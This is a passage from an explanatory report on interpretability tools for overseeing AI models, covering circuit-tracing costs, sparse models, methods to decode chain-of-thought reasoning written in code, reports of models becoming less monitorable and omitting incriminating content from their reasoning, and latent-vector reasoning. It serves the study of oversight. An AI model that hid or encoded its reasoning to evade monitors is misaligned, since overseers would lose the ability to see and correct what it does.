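Ameisen and colleagues also estimated the computing needed for two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours. The larger model therefore needs 18 times the computing, though it is only 4.5 times as large. Its transcoder has more features and uses more training text, and each feature is also larger because a cross-layer feature has a separate output vector for every later layer. Two estimates are a weak basis for a trend, but if computing kept rising roughly with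 the square of model size, a trillion-parameter model would need tens of millions of H100 hours.

Researchers can reduce this in several ways. Only a small fraction of features are active on any token, so software that skipped the inactive ones could in principle cut the computing by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Ordinary transcoders are smaller for the same number of features, though Ameisen and colleagues found that overall they performed no better for the same amount of computing. Circuits built from raw neurons need no transcoder. Researchers can also reuse a transcoder for every later circuit in the same model.

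Storage needs also grow with the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The company adapted software built for serving models to users, and the job took six hours on ten machines with eight chips each. A simpler approach would have taken close to a week. A cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer, or about 2,000 terabytes for a 60-layer model. Storing that much data is expensive, but it's a familiar engineering problem.

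Goodfire used the Kimi data to train a sparse autoencoder and then steered the model by turning features up or down while it wrote its chain of thought. This didn't show how the features influence one another, as circuit tracing would. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* doesn't show this either. It presents sparse autoencoders for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, with features for typical reasoning behaviour, such as going back to try another approach.

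The R1 work also found that steering the reasoning model failed when applied from the start of the chain of thought and worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some features, too much steering strength brought back the original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. If this is common in reasoning models, researchers who test a circuit at a single strength could wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

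Most published circuit tracing has been done on models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, although Anthropic has traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size it hasn't disclosed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits from models as large as Llama-70B. Its transcoders have eight features for each dimension of the residual stream, compared with 64 in Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small, and both were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama-70B is roughly 600 times as large as GPT-2 small, so transcoders of this size will probably miss many of its concepts.

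Large models often have a different architecture too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tried attribution graphs on two such models, one of which uses 10 of 512 experts for each token. In most layers, the chosen experts together rarely accounted for more than half of the influence in the graph, and a shared expert that processes every token accounted for the rest. Perhaps the chosen experts matter less in those layers, or perhaps attribution graphs don't suit this design. The researchers inspected only a handful of graphs by hand, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

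### Reading time and unexplained error

Once the transcoder exists, computing a graph takes seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Understanding the graph takes far longer. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Anthropic's summary of the same research puts the effort at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

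Those hours apply to the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account requires four to eight hours of reading, including the failures. The quarter is an informal estimate for prompts the researchers picked themselves, so the share could be quite different for the prompts that matter most to an overseer. Even the successful accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

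Longer text makes this much worse. With 235 features active per token, a 30-token prompt has about 7,000 active features, while a 5,000-token chain of thought has about 1.2 million. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Pruning typically removes 90% of nodes and 99.8% of edges, but Ameisen and colleagues note that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Each graph also explains the model's output at only one position, so tracing every token of the 5,000-token chain would take 5,000 graphs. At one hour per graph, that is about two and a half years of full-time work.

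More compute doesn't necessarily mean less work for the person reading the features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the largest one for the 18-layer test model, but its reconstruction error was nearly twice as high (21.7% against 11.5%). Adding features lowers the error, with diminishing returns, but it also tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones, so a reader has more features to group by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also saw signs that larger transcoders predicted the effects of interventions slightly less well.

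Feature splitting is a problem in small models too. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results, and had interpretable features for predicting the year a war ended. But one of these features had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and Goodfire suspects many others are like it. The neurons that earlier researchers identified compared years over a much wider range, so the features split a fairly compact mechanism into many special cases.

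People also misread features. Addition is unusually easy to check because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based only on examples of text. For instance, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about features for harmful requests would be harder to find.

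### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Researchers can train a model that is less tangled from the start, rather than untangle an ordinary one. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

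The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

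The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

A slightly more complicated circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is about as good as evidence for a circuit gets, because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

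Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though the model was small and designed to be readable, and they had picked circuits that seemed simple. Part of that time went into removing leftover nodes and checking each description by patching, which Anthropic's estimate of one to two hours doesn't include.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making the model sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Work at this scale continued into 2026. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer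 models trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and accepts that models of this size can't handle abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

A sparse model could still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Both experiments used four-layer models. To make this practical for large models, the researchers suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal.

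### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Features should be useful enough to justify the resources spent finding them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced disappointing results from sparse autoencoders and made the work a lower priority. AI Frontiers describes one test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users write. Ameisen and colleagues likewise list poor performance on classification and steering among the limitations other researchers have found.

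This is strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder as a detector when something simpler is available. It is less relevant to circuits, because a detection task starts with a concept researchers already want to find. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools, such as linear probes (directions in the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples), may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has it. They argue that features are useful because they can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of.

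The negative result is still a warning for circuit work. A sparse autoencoder may perform badly because it misses some of the relevant information, or because the model spreads the concept over too many features for a short list to represent. In either case, a graph built from those features could miss the same information.

### Whether a short explanation exists

AI Frontiers raises a more basic objection. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times shorter than the model. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model that did the same job. Much of a model's size exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A summary leaves these cases out, and they are often the ones in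 which a system does something dangerous.

This argument is convincing against a complete and readable explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, since most of a model's weights have nothing to do with any one of them. For example, nine connections are enough to explain how a small sparse model closes a string. But exceptions are a problem within single behaviours too. The "second item in a list" account of Chinchilla was short and easy to understand, but it was much less accurate when the letters changed. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

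*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers, discusses how much of a model an explanation has to cover. One way to measure this is to replace part of the model with the explanation and see how much of the model's performance remains. The sceptical side argues that an explanation of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have to preserve about 99% of its performance. Most of a model's score at predicting text comes from grammar and common phrases, which much weaker models also predict well. By a rough estimate in the debate, a model that kept less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would be no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore preserve 90% of the performance without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable or dangerous than GPT-3.5.

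The defender replies that GPT-4 succeeds at a limited number of crucial points where GPT-3.5 fails, rather than being slightly better at everything, and that researchers can choose to study those points. Explaining an important part of what happens there, or just the gist, may be enough. The defender admits that this won't work for every purpose. Listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require an explanation something like 99.9% complete, and the explanations available at the time were nowhere near that. The best example in the debate is an attention head in GPT-2 small that reduces copying. A loose explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one for only 30–40%.

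Whether a partial explanation is good enough therefore depends on the claim it has to support. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues needed only one route through the graph and a successful intervention. They could leave the rest of the computation unexplained. But a partial explanation can't rule out a harmful mechanism, because the mechanism could be in the unexplained part. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

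### Using AI to interpret circuits

Lieberum and colleagues ended their Chinchilla study by calling for as much automation as possible. Software now builds the graphs and collects example text for each feature, and language models help score how interpretable the features are. Grouping related features has been harder to automate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a method that clusters a graph's nodes into labelled groups with less human labour. Other projects still depend on people. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

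The estimates of one to two hours and one day both date from 2025 and describe people doing most of the interpretation. AI agents should be able to reduce these times, since much of the work is reading examples, proposing a label and running an experiment to test it, but good figures for the hours saved are hard to find. Anthropic suggests that AI assistance may be needed to make sense of prompts of thousands of words. Gao and colleagues think the main obstacle is the lack of good units to describe a model's computations. If they are right, a more capable interpreter will achieve less than expected until those units improve.

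An AI interpreter could also repeat people's mistakes. Given the same misleading examples, it may mislabel the addition features in the same way, and it could produce thousands of such labels in the time a person takes to produce one. It therefore has to test its labels on new prompts and by intervention, and researchers have to check a sample of those tests. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility that features may one day need to be interpretable only to an AI. Analysis would then no longer be limited by what a person can hold in mind, but overseers would rely on summaries of circuits they could not read themselves.

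## How to decode a chain of thought written in code

Decoding, unlike circuit work, starts from text the model has already written. Before turning to the activations, it makes sense to take the easier steps of noticing that the text is unreadable, testing whether the answer depends on it, and trying to break the code from the text alone. The resulting translation then needs checking.

### Noticing unreadable text

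Nobody can read every transcript of a widely used model, so other models have to do most of the monitoring, and these are often smaller and cheaper than the model they monitor. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that researchers should assess reasoning text partly by how well weaker models can use it. The same idea suggests a simple way to flag transcripts for review. A weaker model tries to summarise each step, and researchers look at the transcripts where it fails.

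Many of these alarms will be false, since a weak model may also fail to follow advanced mathematics or an unfamiliar programming language. A stronger model or a specialist can usually explain those cases. Single odd words are harder to judge. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-5 used harmless words such as "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason. One strange word isn't a code, but it may have a stable private meaning if it keeps turning up at similar points in different transcripts.

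This step can't find steganography, where the text reads normally. That takes a test of what the text does.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and tried them on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The first test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and prompts the model for an answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On those science questions, the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

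In the second test, another model inserts a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and the original model continues from there. For a question about what share of a population owned at least four televisions, the original model correctly calculated 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, it continued from the wrong figure, got 6% and picked a different option. The third test replaces the reasoning with dots to see whether the extra computation that comes with a longer text is enough by itself. In the fourth, another model paraphrases the reasoning. If the meaning survives but accuracy falls, the wording probably held some of the information.

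Lanham and colleagues found that dots gave no improvement and that paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so they saw no sign of encoded reasoning in that model. The result for dots no longer holds for the best models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model, small systems of equations to solve without any written reasoning. It solved 31% when it had to answer at once and 61% with meaningless filler between the question and the answer. A fair test of coded text should therefore compare it with filler of similar length as well as with no text, because code that helps no more than filler may contain nothing to decode.

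Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model uses its reasoning. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the written reasoning more than in any other set except the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the text when they can't do a task well without it. Similarly, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applies the same four tests across languages, reports that reasoning is more faithful in languages with fewer resources, which generally have less text to train on.

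Some of these tests need changes to work on a code. Researchers can cut coded text short or replace it with dots without understanding it, but they can't paraphrase it or insert a meaningful mistake, and random damage might just confuse the model. A cleaner test, which researchers can run before they can read the code, is to transplant a passage from the reasoning on a similar question. Suppose the model answers one question with "Springfield", the capital of Illinois, and another with "Columbus", the capital of Ohio. If putting a coded passage from the second question's reasoning into the first's changes the first answer to "Columbus", the passage probably identifies the state or its capital.

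If none of these changes affects the answer, decoding the text won't explain how the model reached it. The text could still be worth reading, for example if it mentions the model's plans.

### When the text alone is enough

The simplest codes leave the patterns of English visible. In ROT13, E becomes R and "the" becomes "gur", so R is the most common letter and "gur" is one of the most common words. Any cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute also preserves the chance that two letters picked at random from the text are the same. In English that chance is nearly 7%, compared with just under 4% for random letters. A value near 7% suggests that the text is English under a simple substitution.

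In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much coded text it takes before only one reading makes sense. He called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the analyst's uncertainty about the key, in bits. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. D is the redundancy of the language, which is the most information a letter could carry minus the information it actually carries. With 26 letters, the maximum is log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the text around it makes some letters much more likely than others. The redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter, so each letter of coded text reduces uncertainty about the key by about 3.2 bits.

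A shift cipher moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. It has 26 possible keys (counting the one that changes nothing), or 4.7 bits, so U = 4.7 / 3.2 ≈ 1.5, which rounds up to 2 letters. A general substitution cipher can pair the letters in any of 26! ways, or 88.4 bits, so U is about 28 letters, the length of a short sentence. Shannon reported that this agreed well with experience, since messages of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution and messages of 20 usually had several.

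The formula assumes that all keys are equally likely, that the analyst knows the type of cipher and the statistics of the underlying language, and that decoding with a wrong key produces something like a random string. The figure of 3.2 bits is an average over long passages, and the first few letters of a message are less predictable because they have less context. Shannon's example was a passage beginning "creases to", encoded with a random shift. After four letters, two readings were still possible, and the wrong one was more likely, at 63% to 37%. The fifth letter ruled out the wrong reading, so the cipher took five letters to solve instead of the predicted two.

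The formula also doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the solution. Trying half of the 26! keys at a million per second would take about six trillion years. But people solve such puzzles in minutes because they can guess one letter at a time and check whether the guess makes sense elsewhere in the text. If a code doesn't let people check partial guesses, it could have a unique solution that nobody can find.

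A model's private code might replace whole words instead of letters. As a rough illustration, suppose it swaps 10,000 English words for one another at random. The key is then about 118,000 bits long. A word could carry 13.3 bits but carries only about 7, so the redundancy is a little over 6 bits per word and the unicity distance is about 19,000 words. A few long transcripts would supply that much text if they all used the same code, though rare words might not appear often enough to identify.

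The same reasoning applies to whole sentences. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) describes a simulation with 100,000 candidate translators, only one of which is right. Each new sample rules out the candidates that turn it into nonsense, so the average error of the remaining candidates falls. If half of all possible sentences were nonsense, each sample would eliminate about half of the wrong candidates, and 17 samples would leave fewer than one wrong candidate on average.

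Terse reasoning is harder to decode because it has less redundancy. Shannon estimated that deleting the vowels before encoding a message would increase the unicity distance, the amount of ciphertext needed to find a unique solution, three- or fourfold. The formula for unicity distance doesn't apply to alien reasoning, which has no key.

### Reading words from the activations

When the text isn't enough, researchers with access to the model's weights can look at the activations behind it. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* in 2020 after noticing the effect in GPT-2. The logit lens takes the output matrix, which normally scores tokens only after the last layer, and applies it to an earlier one, as *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) writes in a formula (in slightly different notation here):

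z = RMSNorm(s) · W

Here, s is the residual stream at one layer and position, RMSNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, W is the output matrix, and z is the list of token scores. The highest-scoring token is the word closest to what s represents. The lens needs no training and very little computation beyond running the model.

The logit lens works because layers add to the residual stream, so the intermediate vectors are often in roughly the same form as the final one. This isn't true of every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translator for each layer to match the model's final output. Matching the final output is a drawback for decoding, since that output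 is the code. Brauer and colleagues say similarly of their own work on filler that a tuned lens would tend to show the model's final output instead of the intermediate values it used.

### The ROT13 experiment

Fang and Marks tested whether the logit lens could decode an entire chain of thought. They needed a model that reasoned in a code they could reverse, so that they could check the results. None of the open-weight models they tried could reason coherently in ROT13 when asked to, so they trained one. They collected responses to a large set of user prompts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. They converted the reasoning in each response to ROT13 and left the final answer in English. Fine-tuning the same model on 85,500 of these examples took about 25 hours on five Nvidia H200 chips.

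The test had 50 questions about state capitals. One asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify the person (Sally Ride) and then the state (California). The model gave the correct capital 72% of the time. In its coded reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes, which were common but didn't seem to affect its answers. Correct answers correlated more strongly with a close match to the state's name than with a close match to the person's. This suggests that the model used what it had written, although, unlike a transplant, it shows only a correlation.

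These percentages measure how well the model reasoned in ROT13, not how well anyone decoded it. They are also approximate, because a language model wrote 45 of the questions and the answer key has mistakes, such as giving New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in Bristol, England. The decoding results don't depend on the key, because Fang and Marks compared each translation with the model's own reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct.

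To decode the reasoning, they assumed that they no longer had the original model and didn't know the code. They applied the logit lens at each position and calculated the probability the lens gave to the English version of the word the model was writing. This probability was low in the early layers and peaked around layer 58 of 80. For example, while the model was writing the ROT13 for "Roosevelt", the lens showed "Roosevelt".

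The peak probably occurs because the model first produces an English word internally and then spells it in ROT13. In early layers, the model doesn't yet represent the word in a form the output matrix can decode. By the last layer, the coded letters have to replace the English. Fang and Marks compare this with earlier findings on multilingual models, whose middle layers represent many languages in a form close to the dominant one.

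A second experiment suggests that the meaning is present well before layer 58. Fang and Marks recorded the model's activations on a name such as "Sally Ride" and compared them with its activations during the coded reasoning. The two were most similar where the code mentioned that person, and the comparison distinguished the right concept best around layer 20. This method could detect a concept in a coded transcript, but only if researchers already knew which concept to look for.

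### From a list of words to a graded translation

Reading the top word at each position gives a messy list. A ROT13 word takes several tokens to write, so the same English word often appears several times in a row. Fang and Marks removed these repeats. They then told a small model, Llama 8B, that the transcript was corrupted and asked it to reconstruct a readable paragraph from the list. One list includes "find out where Roosevelt was born many was born New York City", which is enough to follow the argument.

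A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, then compared each paragraph with the true reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 (every sentence was about something different) to 10 (every sentence had the same meaning). Fang and Marks included two baselines: the score for the raw ROT13 text and the score for reasoning from two randomly chosen questions. A translation has to beat the second score to show that it recovered anything specific, because all the transcripts in this test discuss states and capitals and contain phrases like "let me double-check".

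Translations from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging several layers around the peak made little difference. The best version used layer 58 and kept only words whose lens score was above a threshold, which removed much of the noise. Fang and Marks show the scores in a chart and describe the accuracy as substantial.

One of their transcripts shows what such a score can miss. The model reasoned that Hillary Clinton was Secretary of State in 2009 and served under Barack Obama. The word list included "Cond" in several places, along with "Clinton" and "Obama". From this list, the small model wrote that Condoleezza Rice held the post under George W. Bush, then later in the same paragraph that the Secretary was Clinton. "Cond" might be noise, or it might be a trace of a name the model considered but didn't write, since Rice held the post until January 2009. But "Bush"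 isn't in the list, so the small model must have added him from its training.

The translation about Sally Ride has a less obvious error. It gives her birth year as 1951, but the model's reasoning contained no birth year, only that she went into space in the 1980s. Because the year is correct, checking the facts would not expose the addition. The translation also gives her birthplace as Sacramento, which appeared in the reasoning only as the capital of the state where she was born. These errors are small for someone interested in the general line of thought, but similar ones would be serious if the question were which file an AI agent meant to delete.

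### How far the result applies

ROT13 is a shift cipher, so nobody needs activations to read it. The experiment matters because the logit lens doesn't rely on the cipher being simple. If a model represents an English word internally and then encodes it, the lens could in principle show the word however complicated the code is. This would be a large advantage over working from the text when a code has a very long unicity distance.

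Fang and Marks point out that their training method may have made this more likely. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how much the weights can change, and trained the model on direct translations of the original model's English reasoning. The easiest way to learn the task may have been to keep the English representations and add an encoding step near the end. The training also left the output matrix unchanged, so the lens could still use the original directions for English words.

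Fang and Marks expect that a code in a real model would probably come from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may not constrain how the model writes its reasoning. Such a code might not match English word for word, and the model's internal representations could move away from English along with its text. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models that think in English and write in code, but weak evidence about models that have stopped thinking in English. They suggest repeating it with a model that learned its code through reinforcement learning.

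Even ordinary models don't always use English internally. Some of the word lists from this experiment contain Chinese words for "therefore" and "answer". When Brauer and colleagues looked for the names of cities and chemical elements in the activations of two Chinese models, they accepted matches in English or Chinese. A decoder that kept only English words would lose some of the reasoning.

### Checking a translation without the original

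With a real code, we have no true text to compare a decoding against. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives three English translations of a passage in Santali, an Indian language with little training data. One is about a religion, one about a railway line and one about wild animals. Only one is faithful, and a reader can't tell which from the English alone.

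If the translation comes from a key, the first check is to apply the same key to new text. Shannon's rule was to trust a solution that works for much more text than the unicity distance and to be very suspicious of one that works only for about that length or less. Someone who solves a short passage with a complicated system of exceptions may have invented the meaning.

If a model wrote the translation, researchers need to know how much of it was guesswork. Brauer and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", which DeepSeek V3 answered after meaningless filler tokens. The researchers used the logit lens to list the 50 most prominent tokens in DeepSeek's activations, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what DeepSeek had been reasoning about, without showing it the question or the answer. On the questions DeepSeek answered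 correctly, Sonnet identified both atomic numbers 82.3% of the time.

They then changed the list. Sonnet's success rate fell to 36.4% with only the numbers left in, and to 39.2% with all the words left in but the two correct numbers replaced by random ones. Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet was using words such as the names of elements to choose among numbers that were really in the list. That explains much of its success, but Sonnet still found both numbers in 39.2% of cases after they were removed, presumably by recalling them from the elements' names. On the systems of equations, which used random numbers and nonsense names, Sonnet did no better than taking the top tokens (about 82% either way). Questions like these test a decoder better because its background knowledge doesn't help.

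Paradise and colleagues propose another check that needs no reference translation. The translator translates each segment without seeing the others. A judge then sees the translated segments in their original order and in a shuffled order, and picks the one that makes more sense. The original order should win only about half the time if the translator invents each segment separately, but more often if the translation is faithful and the reasoning is connected. On human languages with little data, the results correlated highly with a standard evaluation that used reference translations.

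This test wouldn't work on the ROT13 pipeline as it stands, because the small model was given the whole word list at once and could invent a coherent story. The model would have to translate each step separately, without being given the question. Even then, a good translation could score poorly if the reasoning returned to earlier steps, as it often does when reasoning models double-check their work. A high score wouldn't rule out individual errors either, because replacing Clinton with Rice in every step would leave the order just as sensible.

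Researchers can also test whether someone can act on the translation. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) translated messages that artificial agents sent each other, and tested the translations with games in which one player describes a colour or a bird and the other has to pick it out. For a chain of thought, researchers could remove the final answer from the translation and have a second model use the rest to predict what the first model answered. This test is most informative when the first model was wrong. A translator that relies on its own knowledge will tend to correct the mistake, while a faithful translation should lead the second model to the same wrong answer.

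The strongest check is to intervene on the original model. If a coded word is translated as "Illinois", researchers can replace it with the one translated as "Ohio" and see whether the answer changes to "Columbus". Brauer and colleagues ran a similar test on activations, using pairs of addition questions that differed in one of the two numbers. They copied the activations at the filler positions from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question the activations came from rose 70 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the number produced 93% of that shift, while copying the remaining 41 positions moved the answer by only 12 places. The model was therefore using the information at the positions where the lens had found it.

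## Compressed text, latent vectors and reasoning that is never written down

ROT13 is an easy test of decoding because it preserves everything in the English text. Each coded word has one original, and the model writes as many words as it would in English. Reasoning can also become unreadable in ways that leave less to recover. A model may write tersely and give some words private meanings. Developers may build a model that passes vectors from one step to the next and writes nothing until its answer. A capable enough model may solve the problem before it writes anything.

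### Terse and drifting text

Readers can work out an unfamiliar word because ordinary language is redundant. Suppose a model writes, "Springfield is the zorb of Illinois, so the answer is Springfield." Someone who has never seen "zorb" can guess that it means "capital", because the rest of the sentence leaves few alternatives. If the model writes only "zorb IL, ok", the reader has too little context to guess and has to look for the same word in other transcripts.

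Shannon's unicity distance gives a rough idea of how much harder compression would make decoding. If a model expressed the same reasoning in half as many letters, each letter would carry about 3 bits instead of 1.5, and the redundancy would fall from 3.2 bits per letter to 1.7. A substitution cipher would then take about 52 letters to solve instead of 28. Those 52 letters hold as much reasoning as 104 letters of ordinary English, so the analyst would need nearly four times as much of the model's reasoning. If the text shrank to just under a third of its original length, no redundancy would remain, and every key would give a plausible reading however much text the analyst collected.

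A model that only drops articles and pronouns is far from that limit, and drifted text isn't a strict cipher, since most of its words keep their usual meaning. But the calculation shows why text that is both terse and full of private vocabulary is harder to read than text with only one of these features. Terseness removes the context a reader would use to work out the private words.

Both have appeared in models trained with reinforcement learning, and the evidence now goes beyond the odd words noticed in o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's more systematic tests of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can generally follow the reasoning, but unclear phrases are more frequent than before. AISI expects that some of these phrases,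 though not all, would make sense with the right context, and gives the example of a set of classification levels from OpenAI's own cybersecurity rules.

That example suggests that the difficulty depends partly on who is reading. A developer who has the internal document can look the phrase up, while an outside auditor may have to decipher it. Phrases that come from no document are harder for everyone, because the only evidence of their meaning is how the model uses them.

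AISI tested legibility on single exchanges and had limited time. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a multi-step task. Since AI agents do most of their work over many turns, the single-exchange result may be too favourable. Outside readers can also have no text to read. AISI did not consistently receive summaries of Astra's reasoning through OpenAI's API, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

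The evidence on whether models' written reasoning can be monitored became less reassuring during 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make monitoring much harder. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling the content of its written reasoning when instructed to. In a December 2026 AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

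Only part of this decline is a loss of legibility. A chain of thought can be in clear English and still leave out the step an overseer needs, and no decoder can recover a step that isn't in the text.

### Feeding vectors back instead of tokens

An ordinary model discards most of what it has computed each time it writes a token. In GPT-2 small, the final vector at each position has 768 numbers. The model uses this vector to score a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the software picks one. The chosen token carries at most about 16 bits, and it becomes the input to the first layer at the next step.

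Latent reasoning models skip the choice. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, study two such designs, Coconut and CODI. If hₖ is the final vector at step k, the input to the next step is:

- ordinary text: xₖ₊₁ = E(token chosen using hₖ)
- Coconut: xₖ₊₁ = hₖ
- CODI: xₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ)

E looks up the chosen token's vector in the model's embedding table, and f is a small two-layer network that helps the model distinguish latent vectors from ordinary tokens. A special marker starts the latent phase, which lasts a fixed number of steps (six in this study). A second marker then switches the model back to text for the answer.

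Both designs use written reasoning in training. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces the steps with vectors one at a time until no written steps remain. CODI trains a version that reasons in words together with one that reasons in latent vectors, and pushes the latent version's internal state at one key token to match the other's.

Latent reasoning is attractive because it takes less computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 small in several ways and tested it on grade-school arithmetic problems. The version that wrote out its reasoning got 41.6% right, using an average of 31 tokens per problem. CODI got 42.2% with about 12 tokens, and Coconut got 33.1% with about 9. A version trained to answer immediately got 16.8%.

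### Whether the vectors are doing anything

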